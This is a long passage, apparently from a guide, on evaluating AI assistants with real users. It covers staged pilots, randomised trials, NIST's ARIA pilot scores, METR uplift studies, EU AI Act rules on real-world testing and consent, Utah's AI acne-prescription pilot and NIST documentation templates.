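| Limited pilot: a small group uses the system for real | What goes wrong in practice? | Close supervision and a quick way to correct errors | The people in the pilot | Volunteers differ from other users, and there is no comparison group |
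| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets the system | Does the system cause better results than the existing service? | Hundreds or thousands of participants and months of follow-up | Both groups, since either service may turn out worse | People drop out, or the comparison group uses other AI tools |
| Staged release: the share of users grows in steps | Do the results hold with more people? | Monitoring, and keeping the old service running | A growing share of the public | The mix of users changes between steps, and managers want to press on |

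Silent running is an easy way to see how the assistant handles the questions residents are asking this week. Suppose a resident writes "letter came, what now". A caseworker would ask which letter, but the assistant guesses. Testers can see the guess, but they can't tell whether the resident would have corrected it, because the resident never sees the assistant's answer. Caseworkers also shouldn't see that answer before they send their own. Some would copy it, so their answers could match the assistant's even when it was wrong.

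A limited pilot finds problems that nobody had listed, but it measures benefits badly. If complaints in the pilot district fall by a fifth in May, that may be because the rent letters went out in April. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the letters reach both groups. The office should randomise households rather than individuals, since a couple who share a phone could otherwise be split between the groups.

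A staged release is often just an ordinary launch. It works as a test only if the office has decided in advance what would make it go back a step and has kept enough caseworkers on the phones to do so.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has itself tried a scripted field test, together with two other kinds of testing, in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The programme doesn't certify products. A NIST division chief told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that one reason to involve people is that they can reveal good and bad effects that nobody knew about beforehand.

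The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's dietary needs, and a forbidden ingredient represented the risks of personalised AI, such as bias. In Pathfinder, it had to give factual travel advice, and an invented landmark represented confident falsehoods. An application violated its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld content the user was allowed to have. The stand-ins kept testers safe, but an application that withholds spoilers may still fail to protect private information such as a tenant's file.

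Applications went through three levels of testing. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts to check whether the application did what its makers claimed. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary aims of their own, such as planning a trip, in what NIST's evaluation plan calls "pseudo-real world conditions". They chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues from the pilot, making 1,582 annotations.

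*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned these judgements into scores with a "measurement tree". The leaves are single answers from annotators or testers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means more risk. Each node above them summarises all the answers to one question. The tree then combines the questions into one score for annotators and one for testers, and averages the two to get a score for each of the three levels of testing. The overall score is the highest of these three. Anyone who sees a high overall score can trace it back down the tree to the question that caused it.

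The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its overall score was 6.30 because the method uses the worst of the three levels, whereas an average would have been about 4.2. Using the worst level makes sense for a risk score, because happy testers shouldn't cancel out a serious fault found elsewhere. But it also means the overall score can come from the level with the least data.

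Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between 6.30 and 2.80. The field testers may have missed problems that the annotators noticed in model testing, the application may have performed poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled how people plan meals. The published scores help narrow down the reasons because annotators answered the same five questions at every level.

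| What annotators looked for in the meal planner | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 | 3.15 | 1.88 |
| Query not represented in the response | 7.00 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Guardrail violation | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Average of the five | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

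The gap seems to come mainly from the prompts, not from lenient testers. Leaving out the testers' ratings hardly narrows it, because the annotators' own average falls from 6.30 to 2.84. Even the red team, which was trying to make the application fail, got better results from it than the script did.

NIST (2025) published all eight scripted prompts, which are odd. The first seven ask for Independence Day hamburgers and hot dogs, variously for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease or "the more raw, the better". Five open like replies, with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", and would make little sense if the application received each prompt on its own. A field tester who wanted a quick dinner without nuts was probably making an easier request. These differences don't show that the meal planner worked well, since out-of-date information was a bigger problem in field testing than in the scripted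 tests.

Sample size may also have contributed. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores in model testing came from small samples. For the three applications whose scores they published, they had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. One step on the field testers' seven-point questionnaire equals 1.67 points in the tree, so one tester's mood could noticeably change a score.

The annotators were often unsure as well. They made 964 judgements on the risk questions before calibration, the step in which annotators align their standards. On whether the application had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer meant that they didn't reach this question. Among the cases that did reach it, the violation rate was between 25% and 40%, depending on how many of the undecided cases were violations.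 A calibrated set of 267 judgements has 49 violations, or 18%, and no undecided cases. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so the lower figure doesn't show that calibration removed false alarms, but a range from 18% to 40% is too wide to judge the application against any pass mark.

At least one item probably measured something other than the applications. In field testing, the annotators' score for low-value information was 7.41 for the travel planner and 7.42 for each of the other two applications. In red teaming, it was 4.69 for all three. Applications that do different jobs are unlikely to produce such similar amounts of low-value information, so these scores may reflect the annotators' standards or the way NIST combined the answers. The scores come from a category with only two annotators and 65 annotations.

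The scores don't yet include a margin of uncertainty, and Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe applications rather than rank them. A housing office could still copy the design, preferably with the same cases at all three levels. If the script and the residents' questions cover the same lodger, a difference between their results has fewer possible explanations.

### Uplift studies

ARIA had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether anyone planned a better meal with the application than without it. Uplift studies make that comparison. Employers use them to find out whether a tool saves time, and developers and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model is, for example by comparing how far novices get in a hazardous laboratory task with and without it.

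NIST published its first draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. An organisation that plans a study this winter will therefore be using advice that may change.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran that study between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, of about two hours each, in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

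METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run code on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

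They don't trust these figures because too many developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so a tenfold gain never entered the data. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

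Timing also became unreliable, because developers did other work while an agent was running. Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger than their estimate, but call their data very weak evidence of how much larger. An employer who still quotes the 19% slowdown in late 2026 is therefore relying on a result from tools that developers have largely abandoned, and the follow-up doesn't provide a good figure to replace it.

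The same thing could happen in the housing office. Suppose it lets caseworkers use AI drafts for replies and later wants to measure the time saved. By then, the caseworkers who benefit most may refuse to work without the tool, or quietly save the hardest letters for days when they can use it. The best time for a trial is before most people depend on the system.

Evaluators who have missed that moment can still compare one AI with another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not hold back awkward tasks, and nobody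 had to work without AI. But the result covers only one task, and it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all.

Surveys are far cheaper than any of these trials. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of the increase in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of these gains. The 2025 trial gives another reason for doubt, because its developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

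#### What happens when the AI is gone

An uplift study can also miss harm that appears later. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

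The first group might have been weaker at maths, or suddenly losing the sidebar might have disrupted people's work. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people, tested their ability first and gave the control group a similar sidebar. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Across all their experiments, which also covered reading comprehension, they tested 1,222 people and saw the effect after only about ten minutes of using AI.

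Ten minutes of working on fractions may not resemble months of office work, but a trial closer to a workplace had a related result. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT, and training in its use, for data science tasks outside their expertise. Among 573 participants, those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, the researchers found no evidence that these consultants were any better at answering technical questions without it. In the fractions experiment, by contrast, the AI users did worse than people who had never had help.

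If an office plans to keep the tool, its staff's lack of lasting knowledge matters only when the tool fails or gives a wrong answer that somebody needs to catch. A trial of AI drafts for caseworkers should therefore include a morning when everyone answers the same 20 letters without the system.

### Shared panels and open-world evaluations

Few organisations can afford to run their own trial of every product. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to run large evaluations that many organisations can use. Schwartz and Waters, who both helped design ARIA, describe a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks remotely. Participants would use or ignore the AI as they liked and report what they did with its answers. The software would log how many steps they took, whether they overrode a recommendation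 and whether they went back to their old way of working.

FRAME also plans to run the same scenarios through scripted chatbot sessions, and to have both people and a language model code the results using shared rubrics. Using the same scenarios would avoid the main difficulty in interpreting the results for ARIA's meal planner, where the scripted requests differed from the ones people made. A "metrics hub" would then publish measures such as rework, abandonment and how well a system serves speakers of different languages.

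Schwartz and Waters describe a plan, and FRAME was still developing the infrastructure when they wrote. Panel members would also work on stand-in tasks, with no home at risk. The organisations that sponsor an evaluation help to shape its scenarios, so a sponsor with a product to defend could prefer easy ones. To counter this, FRAME intends to produce its measures outside vendors' own reporting, under academic and community standards. Requiring sponsors to agree to publication before they see any results would also help.

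In an open-world evaluation, researchers closely study one or a few attempts at a long, messy, real-world task instead of collecting a large sample. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed the term in 2026. In their first evaluation, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with a single, avoidable human intervention. Hong's tests of models on Epoch AI's own work are similar in that people graded each piece of work by hand.

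Such a test can reveal an ability long before a benchmark covers it, and the full log shows where the agent got stuck. Like a red-team transcript, it can't show how often a result would recur, and the agent's next five attempts to publish an app might all fail. The housing office could run a similar test by taking one invented family through a whole claim, from the first confused message to the payment, and having a caseworker read every step. This would take a day or two and might well reveal a problem that 1,000 separate questions can't, such as the assistant contradicting on Thursday the good advice it gave on Monday.

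### Slow, costly and out of date

The usual objection to field studies is that the system has changed by the time the results are published. The Oxford trial, published in 2026, used models from 2024. METR's first trial began to look dated within months, and its second had problems because the participants' habits had changed. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* describes the original trial as the best available evidence on developers' productivity, but says nobody is likely to repeat its measurements now that AI tools are so common.

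Researchers are producing evidence faster, at least in some fields. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education in November, up from 20 in March. However, only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools. The review warns against generalising from the findings, which are of little help to a school unlike any of those studied.

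Schwartz and Waters reply that testing with people is slow partly because everyone builds their own process from scratch, and that standing panels and shared methods would make it faster and easier to repeat. METR's fixed task saves time in another way, by needing only one working day from each participant. Both approaches move testing further from real use.

The objection is strongest against studies meant to settle how "AI" affects productivity in general. An employer can learn very little about Claude Fable 5.2 from a figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But findings about people should last longer. After the vendor has changed models twice, residents will probably still leave out the lodger and read "may be entitled" as a promise. An evaluator who knows about these habits can build them into the next automated test.

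The objection hardly applies to an organisation that tests the version it is about to release, because its results don't need to be useful a year later. The organisation has to supervise the first weeks of use anyway, so the extra work of a pilot is mainly record-keeping. The main risk is that the vendor updates the model partway through. The contract should require the vendor to freeze the version for each stage, and if a security fix makes that impossible, the organisation should repeat the stage.

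### A staged trial for the housing office

The plan below starts once the assistant has passed the launch test and the office has any consent and official approval it needs. Stages 3 to 5 cover everyday questions only, and the assistant passes anything about evictions, appeals or income limits to a caseworker. If all goes well, the office can repeat those stages for high-stakes questions.

| Stage | Length and size | Who relies on the answers | Stop if |
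|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scripted field test | 2 weeks; 40 residents, with two invented cases each | Nobody | Fewer than 68 of the 80 conversations leave the resident with the right next step |
| 2. Silent running | 4 weeks; 500 real enquiries | Nobody | 449 or fewer answers are right, or 6 or more are harmful |
| 3. Limited pilot | 6 weeks; one district, with caseworkers reading every conversation by the next morning | Residents who choose the assistant | 3 of the first 100 conversations contain a harmful answer, or the assistant answers an eviction question itself |
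| 4. Randomised trial | 4 months; 900 households in each group | Half of the households | At a monthly check, 20 more households have missed a deadline with the assistant than without it |
| 5. Staged release | 4 weeks each at 10%, 30% and 100% of enquirers | A growing share of residents | Fewer than 85 of 100 sampled answers are right, two weeks running |

A stopping rule can stop an assistant unnecessarily or fail to stop one that should be stopped. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, an assistant has about an 8% chance of having three or more harmful conversations in the first 100, which would trigger a false alarm. If the true rate is 5%, the rule would stop the assistant about 88% of the time. Waiting for a fifth harmful conversation would almost eliminate false alarms, but more households would get bad advice before anyone acted. A false alarm delays the office by only a few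 weeks, so three is the better limit.

A caseworker who finds a harmful answer should phone the household that day, whatever the count. The caseworker on duty should be able to switch the assistant off without asking anyone, but only the head of benefits should be able to switch it back on.

In the randomised trial, the office measures how many households hand in a complete application on time. Say 80% do so with the existing service. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%, the office needs about 900 households in each group:

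*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The first two numbers set the risk of a false positive at 5% and the chance of missing a real effect at 20%. The terms in the next bracket are the variances of the two groups, and 0.05 is the difference the office wants to detect.

The monthly checks are meant to catch harm. If about 3% of households normally miss a deadline, the chance of an unnecessary stop is under 1%, even with several checks. The office shouldn't use the same checks to declare success early, because testing for success five times would raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. It should wait for results from all 1,800 households before deciding whether the assistant helps.

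The whole plan takes more than nine months, and the manager promised the mayor a launch in March. If a stage has to be dropped, the randomised trial is the one to drop. An office with 40 new applications a week would need 45 weeks to recruit enough households. A smaller trial is hardly worth running, because with 100 households per group the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 11 percentage points either way. Ten cities that bought the same assistant could each recruit 180 households and finish recruiting in about five weeks, though they would then have to wait for those households to complete their applications. Without such partners, the office can go from the pilot to 10% of enquirers. It would still learn whether the assistant does harm, but it couldn't claim that the assistant gets more families their benefit on time.

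## Legal conditions for testing on the public

Residents in the housing office's scripted field test agree to take part, and a bad answer does them no harm. The randomised trial assigns households to a service at random when they apply for a benefit they can't do without. These households did not seek to join an experiment, and a wrong answer could cost them money.

The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The "subjects" are the people who participate in the test. It isn't obvious that a resident participates when a clerk runs the resident's application through the system. The resident should count,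 because subjects can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed, and that right would be of little use if only the clerk had it.

### Which tests Article 60 covers

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox (a testing scheme supervised by an authority). The article originally covered only the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and eligibility for benefits. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, but other laws on testing those products still apply.

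If the housing assistant only explains the rules, the office can probably pilot it without following Article 60, though data protection law still applies. If the assistant works out whether a household qualifies, Article 60 probably applies. The vendor then has to seek approval, because the article is addressed to providers, and the office can take part as the vendor's partner.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Most duties for Annex III systems start only in December 2027. Until then, a vendor can sell an eligibility assistant without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to seek approval just to test one.

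### From the testing plan to the final outcome

The provider first writes a real-world testing plan describing the test's objectives and methods, where and how long it will run, whom it involves, and how the provider will monitor it. The Commission must adopt an act specifying the plan's contents in more detail, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026. Providers therefore have to work from the Act's short definition of the plan.

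The provider submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. This stops an understaffed authority from holding up a small firm for a year. It also means that a test on benefit claimants can start before any official has read the plan, so the office shouldn't assume from silence that somebody checked it.

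The provider also registers the test in an EU database. The EU AI Act's *Annex IX* (2024) lists an identification number, the contact details of the provider and deployers, a brief description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and any suspension or termination. Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and tests on critical infrastructure go into national registers. Under Article 71, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entries for other tests unless the provider agrees to publish them. The housing office could make publication a condition of taking part.

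A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. This rules out the randomised trial for a single city. The estimate of 45 weeks for recruitment assumed that every household would agree to take part, and if only 60% agree, recruitment takes 75 weeks. Ten similar cities recruiting together could finish in under eight weeks.

During the test, the vendor and the office must both assign qualified people with the authority to oversee it. They must also protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Inspectors can visit unannounced.

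The EU AI Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The office can correct a wrong refusal by paying the benefit late, but it can't correct a missed appeal deadline unless somebody has the power to accept a late appeal, and payment can't reverse an eviction. Before the test, the office should list each kind of output and who can reverse it, and leave any that nobody can reverse to caseworkers.

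The provider must report serious incidents to the authority and fix the problem immediately, or suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A household's loss of one month's benefit might not count, so the office still needs its own stricter stopping rules. When the test ends, the provider must tell the authority the final outcome.

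The provider is liable for damage under existing EU and national law. Article 60 doesn't create a compensation fund, so a resident may still have to prove in court that the assistant caused the loss. The vendor and the office must sign an agreement on their responsibilities, and this agreement could include a simpler way to compensate households.

### Consent and its exceptions

Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act (2024), subjects must give informed consent before they take part in a test. The provider must explain in clear language what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. It must also tell subjects that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and how to ask for a decision by the AI system to be reversed. The provider must give them the test's identification number and a contact, date and keep the consent,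 and give each subject a copy. Processing personal data also requires a separate legal basis.

A signature doesn't prove that the choice was free. If the assistant answers at once and the phone queue takes 40 minutes, a parent with a deadline that afternoon may feel they have only one option. The office should keep enough caseworkers on the phones that people who refuse don't have to wait longer.

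Withdrawal can also distort the results. Subjects may ask for the permanent deletion of their personal data, and households that had a bad experience are probably the most likely to ask. The remaining records would then make the assistant look better than it was. An anonymous count of withdrawals in each group would at least reveal the problem.

Testing without consent is allowed only in law enforcement, and only when asking people would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then harm the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. For example, police could check whether software finds volunteers in a crowd, but stopping a passer-by because of a false match would break the condition against harm.

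The consent rule gives the few hundred people in a careful trial a right to refuse that thousands of later applicants lack. Once the vendor has assessed its own system and put it on the market, the office can use it on every applicant. The AI Act requires the office to inform them, but not to ask for their consent. The justification is that a system on the market should already meet the Act's requirements, but this is weaker when only the vendor has checked. The rule also gives vendors a reason to skip the trial.

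### Cars, trains and Article 60a

Article 60a, which the European Union added in July 2026, covers products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, trains and aircraft. National governments can choose whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. A government that allows them must set up a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and a lack of response doesn't count as agreement.

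The new article keeps the rules on consent, time limits, oversight, incidents and liability, but omits registration in the EU database and the requirement that outputs be reversible. The second omission is understandable, since a collision can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard from the tests where mistakes can do the most physical damage. Governments must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They will also have to decide what consent means on a public road. A cyclist beside a test car can't sign a consent form as its passenger can, and the Act is unclear on whether the cyclist counts as a subject.

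### The sandbox alternative

In a regulatory sandbox, the provider and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. If the plan includes real-world tests, it incorporates the testing plan. Providers remain liable for damage, but they avoid fines under the AI Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. At the end, they get a report they can use in their conformity assessment.

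A vendor that doesn't know how the rules apply to its product should probably choose a sandbox, while one that mainly needs data is probably better served by Article 60. The law firm Taylor Wessing warns that taking part in a sandbox can be very complex and challenging for providers. Draft rules would make participation free for small firms and let authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

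The vendor may also have to wait for a sandbox. The amending law moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, and the Council of the EU describes an EU-level sandbox that would start in 2028.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

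The legal basis is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It relaxes certain state rules for Nolla for 12 months and disclaims state endorsement of the product. Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Every party must sign any change to the testing proposal, which is stricter than treating silence as approval. But the contract is also more permissive than Article 60, which wouldn't override a national law that lets only doctors prescribe.

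The number of patients is large enough to find common errors but not rare ones. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, assuming somebody notices every case.

| True rate of the harm | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients | Among 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

The physician can also stop a bad prescription for any of the first 100 patients, so the results for those patients reflect the AI and the physician together. Only the next 400 show what happens when the AI acts first. If none of those 400 came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.75% by the rule of three, or 75 patients in every 10,000.

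Small groups are even harder to test. If 2% of patients are allergic to an ingredient, the first 500 patients will include about ten with the allergy. The AI could treat all ten correctly and still treat a quarter of allergic patients incorrectly in the long run.

A weekly sample helps detect changes, but it protects very few patients. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20 at random. About 98% of the wrong prescriptions would go unchecked. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the next sample would still contain no errors more than a third of the time. The physician can also tell from a prescription that a cream was unsuitable, but not that the patient developed a rash two weeks later.

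This design is fairly sensible for creams from a short list, because most harms should be mild and patients can stop using the product, but it would be much too weak for blood thinners. Two inexpensive additions would help in either case: messaging every patient after two weeks to ask about side effects, and returning to full review whenever the model changes.

### Supervised learning or a public testbed

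Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) defends the Commission's September proposal for a common approach to sandboxes in all sectors. He sees the proposal as a way to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Member states have since agreed on common principles, as The Brussels Times reported on 4 December in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) criticises the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation, which it argues makes the rules less stable.

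There is little evidence on how well regulatory sandboxes work. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites studies suggesting that sandboxes for financial technology reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment. These are benefits to firms and don't show that customers were safer. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits, and notes that providers might pick the country with the least strict sandbox.

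In an August 2025 count, only Spain had a working AI sandbox, which began with 12 high-risk systems. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 hadn't announced any plans. Spain's authority used what it learned from the sandbox to publish compliance guidelines that December. There don't seem to be any published figures on the use of Article 60, which has applied for only four months. Because the register is closed, outsiders may not be able to count the tests later either.

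The complaint about small firms is only partly convincing. A vendor that tests carefully already needs a plan, a consent form and someone on duty to handle errors, so Article 60 mainly adds registration and a wait of up to 30 days. The worry about exposing the public is harder to dismiss as long as a test can go ahead without anyone reading the plan and without a public record. Publishing the register entries and a short summary of each outcome would take little effort and let other cities learn from the results.

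### Checklist before testing on the public

- Work out whether the system is high-risk and whether real people will be affected. If both are true, use Article 60, Article 60a or a sandbox.
- Check whether national law accepts silence as approval, and keep proof of the date when the provider submitted the plan.
- Get the test's identification number and ask the provider to publish the entry.
- Sign an agreement on who oversees the test, who can stop it and who compensates people.
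- Give each subject a dated copy of the consent form, and make sure that refusing doesn't mean a slower service.
- Name the person who can reverse each kind of output, and keep irreversible decisions out of the test.
- Set stopping rules that are stricter than the legal definition of a serious incident.
- Check that recruitment and follow-up fit within six months, or twelve with an extension.
- Calculate the highest rate of harm that a clean result would still allow, and express it as a number of people.
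- Count withdrawals in each group, and send the final outcome to the authority.

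## Recording the tests and reporting the results

By the end of the launch test, the housing office has 1,000 answers, two sets of marks for each, a folder of settings and a few disputes that a third caseworker settled. The head of benefits needs about a page of this, and the city's auditor may want all of it. Residents mainly want to know whether they can rely on the assistant. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, argue that no single form of documentation can serve all such groups equally well.

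### Three records

The office needs guidance for its staff before the test, an internal record during the test, and a report afterwards.

| | Testing guidance | Internal record | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Staff who run the tests | Auditors, future staff, and anyone who wants to repeat or challenge the test | Buyers, authorities and the public |
| Contents | How to pick questions, marking rules, settings, who signs off, what to do when something breaks | Versions of the system and search index, the exact text sent, every raw answer, each marker's own marks, every version of the answer key, and the reason for each choice | The claim, the system tested, the kind of questions, the result and its uncertainty, the failures, and what nobody tested |
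| Often missing | Marked examples of borderline answers | Abandoned runs | The gaps |

The office can check its guidance by asking a caseworker who wasn't involved to use it to mark 20 answers. If the caseworker disagrees with the original markers on six of them, the guidance is too vague, and next year's score won't be comparable with this year's.

An auditor needs the questions, the settings and the marking rule to repeat a test, and also needs the raw answers and the reasons for those choices to challenge it. The housing plan, for example, counts most referrals to a caseworker as wrong. If the record gives the reason, the vendor can dispute it, and if the record includes the raw answers, the vendor can also work out the score under a different rule.

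The internal record should list what the office couldn't measure and why. The next tester would know to collect more cases after reading "Fairness to student tenants: only nine in the sample", but not after reading "Fairness: not assessed".

People forget their reasons within weeks, so they should write them down as they go. NIST's draft standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), recommends documenting throughout a project, with one person coordinating and the specialists describing their own work. It also warns that compiling a record can copy sensitive data to places with weaker access controls. That could easily happen here, because last year's enquiries contain names, incomes and addresses.

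### NIST's templates for datasets and models

The draft, NIST AI 300-1, is the full version of the documentation proposal that NIST released in July 2026. It covers documents for the public, and NIST expects internal records and documents for customers or regulators to be more thorough. A buyer can therefore reasonably ask a vendor for more than it publishes.

The draft has one template for datasets, with seven main fields, and one for models, with eight. The model fields are identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identification is required; governance is recommended, and the rest, including evaluation, are optional. A document that identifies a model but gives no test results could therefore conform to the standard.

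NIST kept the basic templates loose so they would suit any organisation, and added stricter "profiles". Anyone can write a profile for a particular field, such as medicine, and the draft includes a default one. In the default profile, evaluation becomes a recommended part of a model's documentation, but a document can still conform without it.

| Evaluation field in the default model profile | Status |
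|---|---|
| Methods, including which parts people did and which parts software did | Recommended |
| Description of the test data | Recommended |
| Metrics and results | Recommended |
| Which intended use each result concerns | Required if the document reports results separately for several uses |
| Limitations that the tests revealed | Recommended if users might not notice them |
| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended if this model or a similar one has publicly documented harms |
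| Tests by outside parties, and the access they had | Optional |
| Robustness to attacks and changed conditions | Optional |
| Stability of the results, including confidence intervals | Optional |

The last row is odd. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the information in it helps readers judge whether a performance claim is stable enough to support a decision to deploy, which is a good reason to recommend it. The default profile is also stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset has at least one defined use, its documentation must describe how its quality and suitability were assessed.

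A buyer can fix most of this in the contract. The draft allows a certification scheme to make recommended fields mandatory, and the housing office can do the same as a condition of purchase. The office should also ask which template or profile a vendor's document conforms to, because it can learn almost nothing about testing from a claim to conform to the basic template.

Amironesei and Dunietz accept that more information isn't always better. Details that help a buyer can also help an attacker or expose somebody's personal data. Long documents are hard to read and maintain, and they soon go out of date. They suggest publishing different versions for different readers, although this takes more upkeep, and dividing documents into parts that the organisation can replace separately. The housing office could keep the description of its method on one page and the latest scores on another, so that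 it only has to replace the scores page after a new test.

NIST plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC work on AI.

### Why NIST leaves out whole systems

This draft defines a model as only its architecture and trained parameters. It excludes output filters and everything else that a vendor builds around the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected to this exclusion when NIST published an earlier outline. According to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary of the comments by the civil-society project CADE, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and wanted NIST to acknowledge the importance of system documentation and commit to future work on it.

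NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), which CDT was commenting on, had already explained that the agency excluded system documentation because people have studied and practised it too little for a standard. The July 2026 draft kept the exclusion and left whole systems to future work. It adds that NIST found no principled way to include some components, such as filters, without covering the entire system.

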